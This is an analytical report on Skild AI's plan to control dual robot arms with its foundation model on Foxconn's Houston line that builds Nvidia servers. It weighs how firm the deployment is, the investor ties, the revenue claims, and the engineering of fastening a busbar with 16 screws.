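# Skild AI's robot control model on Foxconn's Nvidia server line in Houston

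## What was announced in March 2026, and by whom?

Skild AI is an American company that writes software for controlling robots. Its main product, the Skild Brain, is a single large neural network intended to control robots of almost any shape, from factory arms to four-legged walkers. In a press release of 16 March 2026, Skild AI (2026) announced two plans. The first was to use the Skild Brain to control pairs of robot arms on the lines where Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, assembles computer systems around Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second was to offer the same model much more widely by working with ABB Robotics and two robot makers in the Teradyne group, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, so that factories could get it in robots they already buy.

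An engineer usually programs a factory robot arm for one repeated movement, with the parts arriving in the same place every time, and has to reprogram it when the product changes. This works well for welding car bodies but rather badly for electronics, where designs change often and many parts are small. Skild proposes to train the robot on data instead. The job it chose for Foxconn, which people still do by hand, involves fitting a metal bar that carries power and then driving 16 screws.

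Blackwell is a generation of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. A Blackwell server rack is a steel cabinet, taller than a person, that holds trays of these chips and the power supply, cooling pipes and cables they need to work as one computer. The best-known version, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. In *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, Sriram reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that the lines are in Houston and produce server racks. Skild called them "Blackwell GPU production lines", but the chips are made elsewhere, and the robots would do mechanical assembly.

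### The companies

Skild AI started in 2023 and is based in Pittsburgh, with Deepak Pathak as chief executive and Abhinav Gupta as president. It sells software for robots that other companies build. In *Announcing Series C* (2026), a post about its January funding round, Skild AI wrote that "live revenue" had grown from zero to about $30 million in a few months of 2025, but it did not define the term. By September 2026, Skild was reporting $100 million in run-rate revenue, according to Popa's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (2026). A run rate scales revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year, so the two figures may well measure different things and can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate.

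Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, is a contract manufacturer that builds electronics, such as the iPhone, that other companies design and sell. Under the Houston plan, it would use the model on its own lines to drive what NVIDIA (2026) describes as Foxconn's "dual-arm manipulators".

Nvidia designs the Blackwell chips and also sells or gives away much of what a robotics company needs to train and run a model. Skild uses the simulators Isaac Lab and Isaac Sim, the Newton physics engine, the Cosmos models for generating synthetic data, and small Jetson computers that run the trained model inside a robot. Nvidia made its robotics announcements that day at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. They covered dozens of companies and included one sentence about the Foxconn plan.

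ABB Robotics is the robot-making division of the Swiss engineering group ABB. ABB said the division had about 7,000 employees, manufacturing hubs in Sweden, China and the United States, and 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion, about 7 percent of the group's total.

Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots are Danish companies owned by Teradyne, an American maker of equipment for testing electronics. Universal Robots makes collaborative robots, or cobots, which are fairly light arms designed to work near people. Mobile Industrial Robots makes wheeled machines that carry goods around factories and warehouses. Skild named Mobile Industrial Robots once in its release and described no use for the model on that company's machines, so for practical purposes the partnership concerns ABB and Universal Robots.

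The robotics industry calls such firms original equipment manufacturers (OEMs). Pathak told Sriram that OEMs with "hundreds of thousands of robots deployed" would give Skild both scale and a "data flywheel", meaning that data from working robots would improve the model, and more robots would then use the improved model.

### What the Skild Brain is

A robot's policy is the function that turns its observations, meaning what it senses, into its next action. A household thermostat has a very simple policy, which switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. When the policy is a neural network, it depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In the training data that Skild calls its richest, the observations are camera images and proprioception, the robot's own readings of where its joints are. The actions are joint torques,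 the turning forces that the motors apply.

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that a company trains on varied data and then uses for many jobs. Chatbots are similar, in that the same model can draft a letter and explain a tax form. Pathak made this comparison in the release, saying robotics was about where language models were "a few years ago".

Robots pose a difficulty that text did not, because they differ in embodiment, or physical form (their joints, limbs, wheels, hands and sensors). A driver who moves from a small car to a delivery van can still drive but has to relearn the turning circle and the length of the bonnet. The change can be greater for a robot, because a different body alters what o and a consist of. A wheeled cart and a pair of arms, for example, have no actions in common. Skild claims that its model can control a robot "without prior knowledge of its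 body form", and lists quadrupeds, humanoids, tabletop arms and mobile manipulators (arms on a moving base). Skild calls this "omni-bodied", though researchers more often say "embodiment-agnostic".

Skild trains its model in stages. The first and broadest is pre-training, which happens before anyone knows what job the robot will do. Skild pre-trains on videos of people and on simulated robots because, as the company points out, there is no "Internet of robot data" to copy the way language-model developers copied text.

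The next stage is post-training, or fine-tuning, which trains the same network further on data from one job and changes its weights. It is like the home cook taking a restaurant job, spending the first week practising the dishes on that menu, and keeping the skill afterwards. Some of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by hand or from a distance while a computer records what the robot senses and how it moves.

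In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model adapts because its input has changed, with o now including an example or a record of what has happened so far. It may lose the new ability once that information is removed. In its longer post of 19 March, *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026), Skild AI credited "in-context memory" with letting the model carry out the Foxconn task over several minutes.

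The slogan at the head of the March release promises robots "without task-by-task reprogramming", but a robot running the Skild Brain still needs training for each new task. In its 19 March post, Skild wrote that it will fine-tune the base model on a small amount of data from any new industrial task. This training replaces writing instructions by hand. The saving could be large or modest depending on how much data "small" means, and neither March text gives a number.

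### How firm the plan was

The accounts differ subtly on the central question of whether the model was running on Foxconn's line in March 2026.

Skild's own release is the most cautious. The company wrote that it "is planning to ship" the model to control dual arms on the Blackwell lines, and in an earlier paragraph that the technology "is to be shipped to production environments". The first phrase appears under the heading "Early Success in Advanced Manufacturing", although both phrases put the shipment in the future. Three days later, under the same heading, Skild wrote "we will ship" and named Nvidia as a partner alongside Foxconn. That post included a video of robot arms doing the assembly task, which Skild said is "currently done by humans at a line in a Foxconn factory". The video may be the early success Skild meant. It is evidence that the model could do the task at least once on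 camera, but not that it was running on a production line.

Nvidia's release used the present tense, stating that Skild "is partnering with Foxconn", which enables Foxconn's arms "to master the industry's most complex manufacturing tasks". Taken literally, such a partnership could exist before any robot reached the factory floor. Nvidia added at the end of the release that many of the products it describes "remain in various stages" and that the company will offer them "on a when-and-if-available basis". This language is standard for a listed company and is not evidence about Skild in particular, but it does mean that Nvidia committed itself to very little.

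Sriram still used the future tense, writing that the model "will power" the robots in Houston, and added that the companies described this as "an early commercial deployment of generalized physical AI". (Physical AI is the industry's name for AI that controls machines.) That quotation appears in neither company's release, so it presumably came from the interviews or a briefing. The headline shortened this to "deploy". Headlines often use the present tense for future events, and a newspaper reader would probably understand that.

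Later retellings described the plan as already carried out. *News on the Shift in the Existing Automation Paradigm* (Hannover Messe, 2026), published on 30 March by the organisers of a large German industrial trade fair, referred to "the recent deployment of Skild AI models on Foxconn assembly lines in Houston" and cited Reuters. This was two weeks after the plan was announced, and the article's opening mentions no new information from that period. Later news fits the cautious reading better. In September, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reported that Skild had tested S1, a newer model, at the Houston factory and was planning a rollout by 2027.

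In March, the Houston location came from Reuters. Neither of Skild's March texts mentions the city, nor does Nvidia's release. Crow's report agrees with Reuters, and there is no particular reason to doubt the location.

None of the March accounts quotes a Foxconn executive, although the factory is Foxconn's. Skild's release quotes Pathak and Gupta, Deepu Talla of Nvidia, Marc Segura of ABB Robotics and Jean-Pierre Hathout of Universal Robots. Nvidia quoted only its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the executives in the Reuters report are Pathak and Talla. The accounts also give no number of arms, start date or price, and no standard of speed or reliability that the robots would have to meet before Foxconn accepted them. They don't show whether Foxconn had by then agreed to buy anything or had only agreed to a trial.

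### Who has money in whom

Several of the companies that praised Skild in March had a financial interest in it or were about to be acquired by a company that did.

Nvidia has the most connections. It owns shares in Skild and supplies the software Skild uses to train the model and the computers that run it. The racks built on the Houston line use Nvidia's chips, so it also stands to gain if Foxconn can make more racks. Talla was open about this last interest, telling Sriram that Nvidia was building "half a trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure" in the United States over three to four years and that the factories would have to become more autonomous for that to happen.

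Reports disagree on Nvidia's role in Skild's latest funding round, in January 2026. Sriram wrote that Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led it together. In its post on the round, Skild named SoftBank as the leader and NVentures, Nvidia's venture-capital arm, as one of the participants. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) gives the same account, citing Pathak. Skild is the better authority on who led its own round, and the Reuters wording looks like a mistake.

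The round raised $1.4 billion and valued Skild at more than $14 billion, which was over three times its valuation seven months earlier, according to Bloomberg. SoftBank had backed Skild almost from the start. Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised Skild on its $300 million round in July 2024, listed SoftBank as one of four lead investors, along with Lightspeed Venture Partners, Coatue and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Skild was then valued at $1.5 billion, so its valuation rose more than ninefold in eighteen months.

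SoftBank also agreed to buy ABB Robotics. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025) gives the price as $5.375 billion for the whole division, which ABB had previously meant to spin off as a separate listed company. SoftBank and ABB signed the agreement on 8 October 2025, five months before ABB and Skild announced their partnership. SoftBank told its shareholders in the acquisition announcement that its existing robotics investments, including Skild, would complement ABB's business. The same document lists Marc Segura as the representative of the new holding company that SoftBank would acquire. Segura later said in Skild's release that the Skild Brain would help ABB's customers "scale industrial-grade automation more quickly".

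SoftBank offered $5.375 billion for a robot maker with $2.3 billion in yearly revenue. Three months later it led a funding round that valued Skild, with $30 million in revenue, at more than two and a half times that price. Investors at that valuation are betting that the control model will be worth more than the machines. They may be right, but the valuation reflects their hopes and isn't evidence of how well the model drives screws.

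The ABB purchase had still not closed in early November 2026. Both sides had expected to complete it in the middle or later part of the year, subject to approval from regulators in the European Union, China and the United States. On 4 November, SoftBank received notice that China's office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the purchase of the business in China, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). The companies had not explained what this meant for the rest of the deal. Leaving out the Chinese business would be hard because China is one of ABB Robotics' three manufacturing hubs.

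The Foxconn plan can be genuine despite these ties. Companies often invest in their suppliers and customers, and a shareholder with a factory to equip has good reason to give a promising product a real trial. Nvidia's interest also works against Skild in one respect. If robots damaged or delayed racks, Nvidia would have fewer systems to sell, and a gain on its Skild shares would do little to make up for that. The ties don't guarantee Skild the business, either. Nvidia develops its own robot foundation models, called GR00T, and its March release describes another company, FieldAI, as building a generalized robot brain with the same Nvidia tools. Other companies can use ABB's arms too; WORKR was integrating its own AI platform with them.

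The ties lower the value of the endorsements. When Talla says that Skild's work shows how models "trained in simulation can be deployed on real robots at scale", he speaks for a company that owns part of Skild and develops the simulators. Segura's praise has a similar problem. Universal Robots has less of a conflict, since Teradyne is not among the investors that Skild named in January, but Hathout spoke only of what the partnership would allow and reported no results. Foxconn is not on that list either, but it builds these racks for Nvidia and has reason to keep Nvidia happy. Still, Foxconn would have to use the robots on its own lines, so a decision to pay for them and keep them running would count for more than all five quotations in the release.

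## Is the model running on the Houston line yet?

The model is probably running there only on trial. By early December 2026, Skild and Nvidia had given fair evidence that it had done assembly work at the Houston plant, but no evidence that it handled a regular share of production. Their statements can seem contradictory because some concern the Skild Brain in general and others concern S1, the version Skild introduced in August. Foxconn also has its own robot project in Houston, which is easy to mistake for Skild's.

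### The plant

In April 2025 Nvidia announced a plan, which it valued at $500 billion, to make AI supercomputers entirely in the United States. Foxconn would build them in Houston, and Wistron, another Taiwanese contract manufacturer, would build them near Dallas. According to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA*, both sites were to start series production in 12 to 15 months, which meant between April and July 2026.

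Wistron more or less kept to this. It opened its Fort Worth plant on 21 July and began mass-producing a circuit board for the GB300, a newer Blackwell system than the GB200 (Lee, 2026, *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard*). The start in Houston is harder to date. In March 2026, a Foxconn engineer spoke of a server production line there that would receive robots in mid-April, so some kind of line presumably existed by then.

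TechInformed reported from Nvidia's Washington conference in October 2025 that the Houston building covers 242,287 square feet (about 22,500 square metres). Foxconn planned it with Omniverse, Nvidia's software for making detailed simulations of real places, called digital twins. Engineers can use the twin to test floor layouts or routes for self-driving carts before installing machines.

Foxconn is also spending $71.9 million to expand another Houston site so it can make more Apple servers, and expects to finish early in 2027, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). News about "Foxconn's Houston AI server facility" may therefore have nothing to do with Nvidia or Skild. Gupta and others add to the confusion by calling the site that makes Nvidia servers "Nvidia's factory", although Foxconn runs it.

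### Foxconn's own humanoids

The first robots Foxconn announced for the Nvidia plant were humanoids. The company said in October 2025 that the factory would be among the first to put robots running Nvidia's GR00T N model on production lines. Skild had no public role in the plant at that time. In a 28 October release, NVIDIA (2025) listed Foxconn among the manufacturers building digital twins and Skild in a separate group of robot developers, alongside Agility Robotics, Amazon Robotics and Figure.

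Foxconn showed its humanoid at GTC in March 2026, the conference where Nvidia publicised the Skild plan. The robot has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. In *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026), Wei-Jiun Lee, a senior robotics engineer at Foxconn, said the company planned to put "fewer than 10" of the robots on a GB300 line in Houston in mid-April. At GTC, the robots used fixed grippers to pass parts, handle materials and fasten screws on an AI server. Asked when they would move on to harder work, Lee replied, "We don't have a timeline." Foxconn declined to comment further on the size of its plans.

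What happened in April is unclear. The closest follow-up is a post NVIDIA published around the start of June, which describes wheeled humanoids "operating in its factories", meaning Foxconn's, and doing jobs like picking up parts and fastening screws with controlled force. The post is about Taiwanese manufacturers and doesn't give the robots' location or number. The Houston trial may have started on time, started late, or been replaced by one elsewhere.

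Skild's project and Foxconn's own humanoid project are easy to confuse because both involve two-armed robots that drive screws into Blackwell systems in Houston, and both companies train their robots in Nvidia's simulators. But the control models have different makers, and Skild's project uses pairs of arms rather than humanoids. A report that humanoids are at work in Houston would therefore not be evidence about Skild. If anything, it would be mildly bad news for Skild, because Foxconn would then have its own robot that could eventually do the same work.

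### What the companies have said about Skild's arms

Five accounts from the late summer and autumn of 2026 bear on whether Skild's arms are in use. On 24 August, The Next Web published *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (2026), a contributed article based on an interview with Gupta. In September, Skild AI published *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, a post about its revenue, and Nvidia published a post about S1. On 18 September, Crow reported Gupta's remarks at a conference in Pittsburgh. In October, Nvidia described its work with Foxconn on assembly robots in a technical post, "The Machines That Make the Machines", which ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) summarised in Russian.

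| Date in 2026 | Source | Subject | Status given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The Next Web | Skild Brain | "now running on assembly lines" in Houston |
| September | Skild AI | Skild Brain | "we are deploying" it with Nvidia and Foxconn |
| September | NVIDIA | Skild Brain | the companies "are deploying" it; work "already in action on the factory floor" |
| 18 September | Crow | S1 | tested at the factory; should be ready to install in 2027 |
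| October | ServerNews | Robots assembling GB300 test trays; Skild and Houston not named in connection with the tests | below target; not ready for mass rollout |

The August article's claim that the model is "now running" is the strongest and the least well supported. The phrase is the writer's, not a quotation from Gupta, and the article uses such words loosely elsewhere. It mentions "the LaGuardia trial" and later describes the model as "deployed at LaGuardia Airport". By that usage, a trial in Houston would also count as a deployment.

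"Are deploying" is harder to interpret. A factory normally installs a new robot, runs it on trial, and tests it against an agreed standard before relying on its output. A company could fairly use the phrase at any point in that process. The rest of Skild AI's post narrows the meaning a little, because Skild describes its work with other customers more cautiously. It is "working towards deploying" S1 at Sumitomo Wiring Systems, which makes wire harnesses, and is "piloting" robots in commercial kitchens with Mitsui, the Japanese trading house. Skild evidently considers Houston further along than Sumitomo, and perhaps further along than the kitchens.

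NVIDIA's reference to the factory floor suggests that the arms have moved out of the laboratory. But it then calls the job with the power bar and the 16 screws "one demonstrated workflow", which suggests that the station does not yet run every shift.

Gupta's remarks are the most specific, but Gupta has every reason to make the product sound finished. Asked about deployment, Gupta said that Skild had "definitely" tested S1 on customers and that "the best example is the NVIDIA factory". The 2027 date is Crow's paraphrase and covers S1 in general, so it may not apply to Houston. Gupta also compared S1 with Skild's earlier model, apparently on the same job, and said accuracy rose from 95 to 98.9 percent.

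Given that comparison, the August and September accounts could both be true if an older version of the Skild Brain was already working in Houston while S1 was still being tested. But if accuracy means the share of jobs done correctly, the older version failed about one time in twenty, and Foxconn could hardly have relied on it without people standing by to correct its mistakes.

The October account is probably the most informative because it is the least favorable to the robots. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) opens with the improvement the two companies announced, but ServerNews gives more detail. A robot had to grip the power bar, put it in place and fasten it at 16 points. It succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against a target of 99.5 percent, and it was slower than Nvidia wanted. Nvidia acknowledged that the technology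 was not ready for mass rollout, citing among other things trouble coordinating the arms when they plugged in connectors.

It is unclear whether this was Skild's model. The matching screw count suggests at least that it was the same job, but Nvidia and Foxconn both have robot projects of their own, and either could have supplied the robots or the model. ServerNews also ends by mentioning the humanoids planned for Houston, which might lead a reader to conclude that humanoids did the tests. Whose model it was may not matter much for deciding whether Skild's arms are in regular production. If it was Skild's, then its own partners judged it unready in October. If it was someone else's, Nvidia and Foxconn were still working on a job that Skild's model would, on the boldest reading, already have been doing for them.

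In the October account, the robots were assembling test trays, which Nvidia uses to check that its computing systems work properly before customers receive them. Nvidia wanted adaptable robots because these trays change often and are made in fairly small volumes, so a fixed automatic line would not be worth building. If Skild's arms do the same job, even a complete success would leave them outside the main flow of server racks.

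The five accounts fit together if Skild, Nvidia and Foxconn have had robot arms doing this job at the Houston plant, have tried at least two versions of the model on it, and don't expect to install S1 for ordinary use before 2027. Some of the trial units may well have gone on to be used.

The plant may be making something else by 2027. Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 that Foxconn would build modular data-centre units in Houston, to a design called DSX POD, for delivery early in 2027, according to *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026) from 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. The units will hold computers from the Vera Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell. Skild sells its model as the answer to this kind of change, so a Foxconn decision to move the arms to a Vera Rubin product would be a better advertisement than anything so far. Nvidia gave no hint of such a move that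 day. The summary at the top of its 1 December press release on American manufacturing (NVIDIA, 2026) covers new factories, training courses and a research network, but doesn't mention robots.

### What the companies have kept to themselves

The later statements fill few of the gaps in the March announcement. Neither Skild nor Nvidia said in September how many arms or stations there were, and everything in their posts would be true even if there were only one pair of arms at one bench. They mentioned "dual-arm manipulators" but didn't name a manufacturer. ABB and Universal Robots both make suitable arms and have partnerships with Skild, but that doesn't show that either company supplied the arms in Houston.

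The most useful missing figure is the share of units that the robots handle each month. "Running on the line" could describe a robot that assembles every tray or one that assembles one tray in a hundred while an engineer watches. The monthly share would let an outsider tell a trial from production without relying on how the work is described.

The value of the contract is also undisclosed, as is who pays. Nvidia owns shares in Skild, so it would have reasons to fund a trial even if the robots saved no money.

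### Skild's business outside Houston

Skild has grown quickly outside Houston. In September it reported more than 60 paying customers. Popa said there had been eight companies earlier in the year and that the robots numbered in the hundreds. The robots move goods, make deliveries, inspect and guard sites, and prepare food. Gupta mentioned cafés in Tokyo and Pittsburgh's airport. NVIDIA called the 60 "deployment partnerships", a looser term that could include companies that have yet to pay.

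Part of the growth came from Skild's purchase in April 2026 of the robotics automation business of Zebra Technologies, an American company best known for barcode scanners. The business includes Fetch, a maker of wheeled warehouse robots that Zebra acquired in 2021. Fetch brings in 4 percent of Skild's revenue, according to Skild AI, so the purchase explains very little of the rise in sales. It may explain more of the rise in customers, because a business that already sold to warehouses presumably brought buyers with it. Skild has not said how many of the 60 customers came from the purchase.

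The $100 million run rate that Skild reported in September is a projection of annual revenue that assumes sales stay at the level of a recent month or quarter for twelve months. Skild did not say which period it used, but one month of about $8.3 million would be enough to reach that figure. If monthly revenue had risen in a straight line from zero to $8.3 million over the ten months since its first commercial deployment, Skild would have taken in only about $42 million over the whole period.

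Skild's headline uses ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue and covers only income that renews, such as subscriptions. But the first sentence of the post uses "annual revenue run rate", which can include one-off payments for installation or machines.

The Next Web gives Skild's 2025 revenue as roughly $30 million "in under six months", which is hard to square with the ten-month timeline. Ten months before September 2026 is about November 2025, so commercial deployments had less than two months of 2025 to produce that money. Some of it may have come from development contracts or paid trials that Skild does not count as commercial deployments. If Skild did earn $30 million in under six months, it was already taking in more than $5 million a month, or $60 million at an annual rate, and the growth to $100 million is smaller than it looks. If the $30 million was itself a run rate,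 sales have more than tripled.

Skild's first commercial deployment must have been somewhere other than the Houston line. It came about four months before Skild announced the Foxconn plan, and even then the company described the Houston work as something it was going to ship.

"Hundreds" of robots means fewer than a thousand, so $100 million a year comes to more than $100,000 per robot each year. That is a lot for a software licence on one machine, so the total probably includes hardware, engineering work or development fees. Skild has published no breakdown beyond the 4 percent from Fetch and 10 percent from what it calls mobility, so it is unknown how much of the rest, if any, comes from Houston.

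## What does the robot have to do, and why do people still do it?

The robot has to lay a metal power bar in a server and fasten it with 16 screws. Factories have had machines that drive screws for decades, but people at Foxconn still do this job by hand. This is probably because the product changes often, and a conventional machine needs a lot of engineering for each version.

### The 19 operations

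In the sequence that Skild AI described in March, the robot picks up and places a busbar, places a "limit block", drives 16 screws one after another, and removes the block. That makes 19 operations, counting each screw as one and picking up and placing a part as one. Skild doesn't explain in its post how the screws reach the screwdriver. If the robot has to fetch each one, the number of movements is much higher.

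A busbar is a solid strip of metal, usually copper, that can carry more current than a conveniently sized cable. The largest one in a Blackwell rack runs down the back. Nvidia rates it at 1,400 amperes in its slides for Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference. That is about seven times the current a typical American house can draw. In the Supermicro version of the rack that ServeTheHome examined, the power supplies sit on shelves at the top and bottom. Each tray connects to the bar as it slides in, so the trays don't need their own power supplies.

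The Foxconn job probably involves one of the smaller busbars that distribute power inside a tray. The 16-screw job that ServerNews described took place on trays, and the screw count also suggests a tray busbar. In Lenovo's *Install the P12V front bus bar*, a service guide for a comparable Blackwell server, a technician fastens a set of bars with 16 screws, eight into the board that holds the Blackwell chips and eight into the host board. Lenovo's *Install the busbar to the rack* lists five screws for the big bar at the back, plus twelve for its bracket. Lenovo's tray is not Foxconn's, and the matching number may be a coincidence, but the tray guide gives a fair idea of the work, including details that Skild left out.

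Lenovo's 16 screws have two kinds of head. If Foxconn's do too, the robot needs a second screwdriver or has to change bits partway through.

Skild doesn't explain the limit block either. It goes in before the first screw and comes out after the last, so it isn't part of the finished server. It is most likely a temporary stop that keeps the bar from sliding or twisting while the screwdriver pushes on it. It could also set the gap between the bar and a neighbouring part.

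### What can go wrong

If the gripper holds a 30-centimetre bar half a degree off, the far end is 2.6 millimetres out of place, which could easily put a hole out of line with its screw. Even with a perfect grip, the holes may not be where the robot expects them. *Meta-learning enhanced adaptive robot control strategy for automated PCB assembly* (2025) lists several causes of this in electronics work: parts bend, clamps hold them imperfectly, circuit boards vary slightly, and the tray may sit a little to one side. Lenovo's bars also fit only one way round. For another bar in the same server, Lenovo's *Install the P12V middle bus bar* warns technicians not to hit the connectors on the chip board, a part worth far more than the bar.

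A misplaced limit block could hold the bar in the wrong position for all 16 screws. At the end, the block might jam against a bar that has shifted, and a robot that responded by pulling harder could move the tray.

*PyScrew* (2025), a collection of 34,182 recorded screwdriving operations, divides the short process of driving a screw into four phases: finding, thread forming, pre-tightening and final tightening. The first phase locates the hole. The screw then forms its own thread in soft material such as plastic, or engages the existing thread if the hole has one. Pre-tightening runs the screw down, and final tightening clamps the parts together.

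Many faults begin before the screw has turned far. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* that a rigid object can move in six ways and that lining up a screwdriver uses five of them; the sixth is the turning. If the bit sits crookedly in the screw head, it can slip and damage the recess. If the screw enters at an angle, its thread can engage the wrong turn of the thread in the hole, which is called cross-threading. Forcing the screw further will then usually ruin both threads. A tilted screw can also jam, particularly when the robot holds its angle too rigidly for the screw to straighten.

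*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) describes more ordinary faults in a robot that assembles vehicle battery housings. Sometimes there was no screw to pick up, the hole was blocked or had no thread, or the screwdriver missed the hole and landed on the casing.

The final tightening has to be accurate too. Lenovo specifies a torque, or turning force, of 1.69 newton-metres, give or take about 3 percent. Too much torque can strip the thread, and too little leaves the screw loose. A loose screw is worse on a busbar than on a cover plate because current has to cross the joint, and a poor joint adds electrical resistance. The heat produced equals the resistance times the square of the current. At 12 volts, one kilowatt requires about 83 amperes, so an extra thousandth of an ohm at a joint carrying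 all of that current would produce about 7 watts of heat in a very small spot.

A cross-threaded screw can reach the right torque while its head is still clear of the bar, so industrial screwdrivers also record the angle turned. A screw that gets tight after too few turns is suspect. The screwdriver in *Few-Shot Learning for Industrial Time Series* (2025) also logged speed and electric current, and the faults in the paper's dataset include dirty and damaged screws.

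The first few screws pin the bar down, and if they pin it slightly off position, the remaining holes may not line up. For one rack bracket, Lenovo requires technicians to fit the four corner screws first and then follow a set order for the other fifty. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study in which 67.6 percent of participants made a mistake, such as getting the order wrong, while tightening just five bolts with a calibrated wrench. Long sequences are hard for robots too. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (2026) states that a robot has to detect each of 20 screws more than 99.5 percent of the time to detect all of them 90 percent of the time.

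Skild hasn't said how the robot's two arms divide the work, but one might steady the bar while the other drives the screws. In that case the screwdriver's push and twist would pass through the bar into the arm holding it, which would have to resist without pushing back too hard. The arms also share a small space and could collide.

### Why contact makes small errors matter

A robot carrying a bar through the air can be a centimetre off course without consequence, but when it reaches the screw hole, an error of 0.2 millimetres can be too much.

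Yue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, quantify the difference for a similar two-armed job, fitting a connector into a drive. The robot could be off by up to 43.75 millimetres when it grasped the cable and 10 millimetres when it passed the connector from one gripper to the other, but only 0.15 millimetres when it pushed the connector in. They score an error by dividing it by the allowed error and squaring the result, so a score above 1 is a failure. An error of one millimetre scores about 0.0005 during the grasp and 44 during the insertion.

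This makes training difficult, because a policy that learns by imitation usually gets the same penalty for a given error wherever in the movement it occurs. Since most of the movement is routine, training does little to improve the last fraction of a millimetre. Yue and colleagues tested π0.5, a general robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on tightening a screw with a tolerance of 0.2 millimetres. After training on 500 demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 20 trials. Adding 100 demonstrations of how to correct mistakes raised that to 14. The researchers got 17 without the extra demonstrations by giving more weight to the moments when the robot was gripping something and moving slowly. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gains were even larger on two connector tasks.

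Contact also produces force, because an ordinary industrial arm keeps pushing toward its programmed position even when something is in the way. Suppose the arm and the parts together give by one millimetre for every 100 newtons. If the program puts the tip of the screwdriver half a millimetre below the actual surface, the arm will press with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The usual remedy is compliance, which lets the tool yield a little through a spring or software that reacts to measured force. Pagliara and colleagues note that nearly all commercial bolting tools include some mechanical compliance.

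Cameras help least at the moment of contact, because the gripper and the tool tend to hide the hole. In *ReTac-ACT* (2026), a policy with both cameras and touch sensors inserted parts 90 percent of the time with a clearance of 3 millimetres and 80 percent of the time with 0.1 millimetres. With the same reduction in clearance, the success rates of two policies that relied on cameras fell from 40 to 15 percent and from 20 percent to zero. NVIDIA lists "contact-aware control" among the requirements of the Foxconn job, but its post doesn't name the sensors that would provide it.

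### How engineers would normally automate the job

A conventional station removes as much uncertainty as possible before the robot moves. A fixture clamps every tray in the same place, and feeders present the bars and screws in a fixed orientation. An engineer then moves the arm to each position it will need, saves these positions as waypoints, and adds commands between them, such as closing the gripper or starting the screwdriver. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a robot that largely replays recorded motions, with little feedback from its surroundings.

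Engineers can add feedback where they need it. If the tray can shift slightly in its fixture, a camera can locate two or three marks on the tray, and software can adjust the waypoints to match. The screwdriver stops at a set torque and records how far it turned. If the reading is normal, a separate program sends the robot to the next hole. If it is abnormal, the program might have the robot back the screw out and try again, then call a person if the second attempt fails.

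Programming a robot with predefined points works well for screws. Grambow and colleagues studied an ordinary Universal Robots arm that worked this way on a battery housing. It picked up, inserted and tightened a screw in about 17 seconds, and the time barely varied over 140 normal runs. The researchers used a learned policy for a different job, plugging in a cable.

A busbar is rigid and its holes are in known places, so a conventional station with a good fixture could probably manage all 19 operations for a single tray design. The case for Skild's model therefore depends on how well it handles something out of place, a failed step, or a design change.

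Some jobs stay manual even in highly automated factories because the positions and shapes of the parts vary. On the electric-motor line where Kim and colleagues worked, machines already did the winding and welding, but a person still fitted and soldered three cables to each motor. The motors arrived in random positions, the cables bent, and the gap around each cable was only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. Depth cameras were unreliable on small or reflective parts, which might also be a problem with Foxconn's shiny metal busbars. But a busbar doesn't bend like a cable, so Foxconn's job is easier in that respect.

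Kim and colleagues at the Korean company Neuromeka automated the motor station by keeping the conventional program and its waypoints and using learned controllers only for the steps that varied. In a run of about five hours at Neuromeka's own factory, 322 of 324 cable operations succeeded. Skild instead uses one neural network for the whole Foxconn sequence. That may be easier to adapt to a new job, but the motor line shows that a factory can handle variation without using a learned model for every step.

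Skild AI has a stronger argument about recovery behaviours, which it wrote are "hard to program by hand", though some are quite easy. When a cable got stuck on the motor line, a force sensor under the motor registered the pressure, and the robot pulled back by 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tried again. An engineer could write a similar routine for one screw and reuse it for all 16. Detecting faults is also feasible, since Grambow and colleagues found that force and motion readings reliably revealed the screwdriving faults in their tests.

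The hard cases leave the tray in a condition nobody planned for. A screw may drop between two components, or the bar may shift after six screws are already in. A person can look at the tray and work out what to do, while a conventional program needs a branch for each situation. A learned policy might cope if its training covered something similar. Skild says the robot in its video adjusts the screwdriver and the placement of parts when something disturbs the setup. Those adjustments are useful, but they are much easier than retrieving a dropped screw or removing a cross-threaded one.

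### Is conventional automation "extremely costly" here?

Skild used that phrase for automating the Foxconn task with existing methods, but gave no price or engineering hours to support it.

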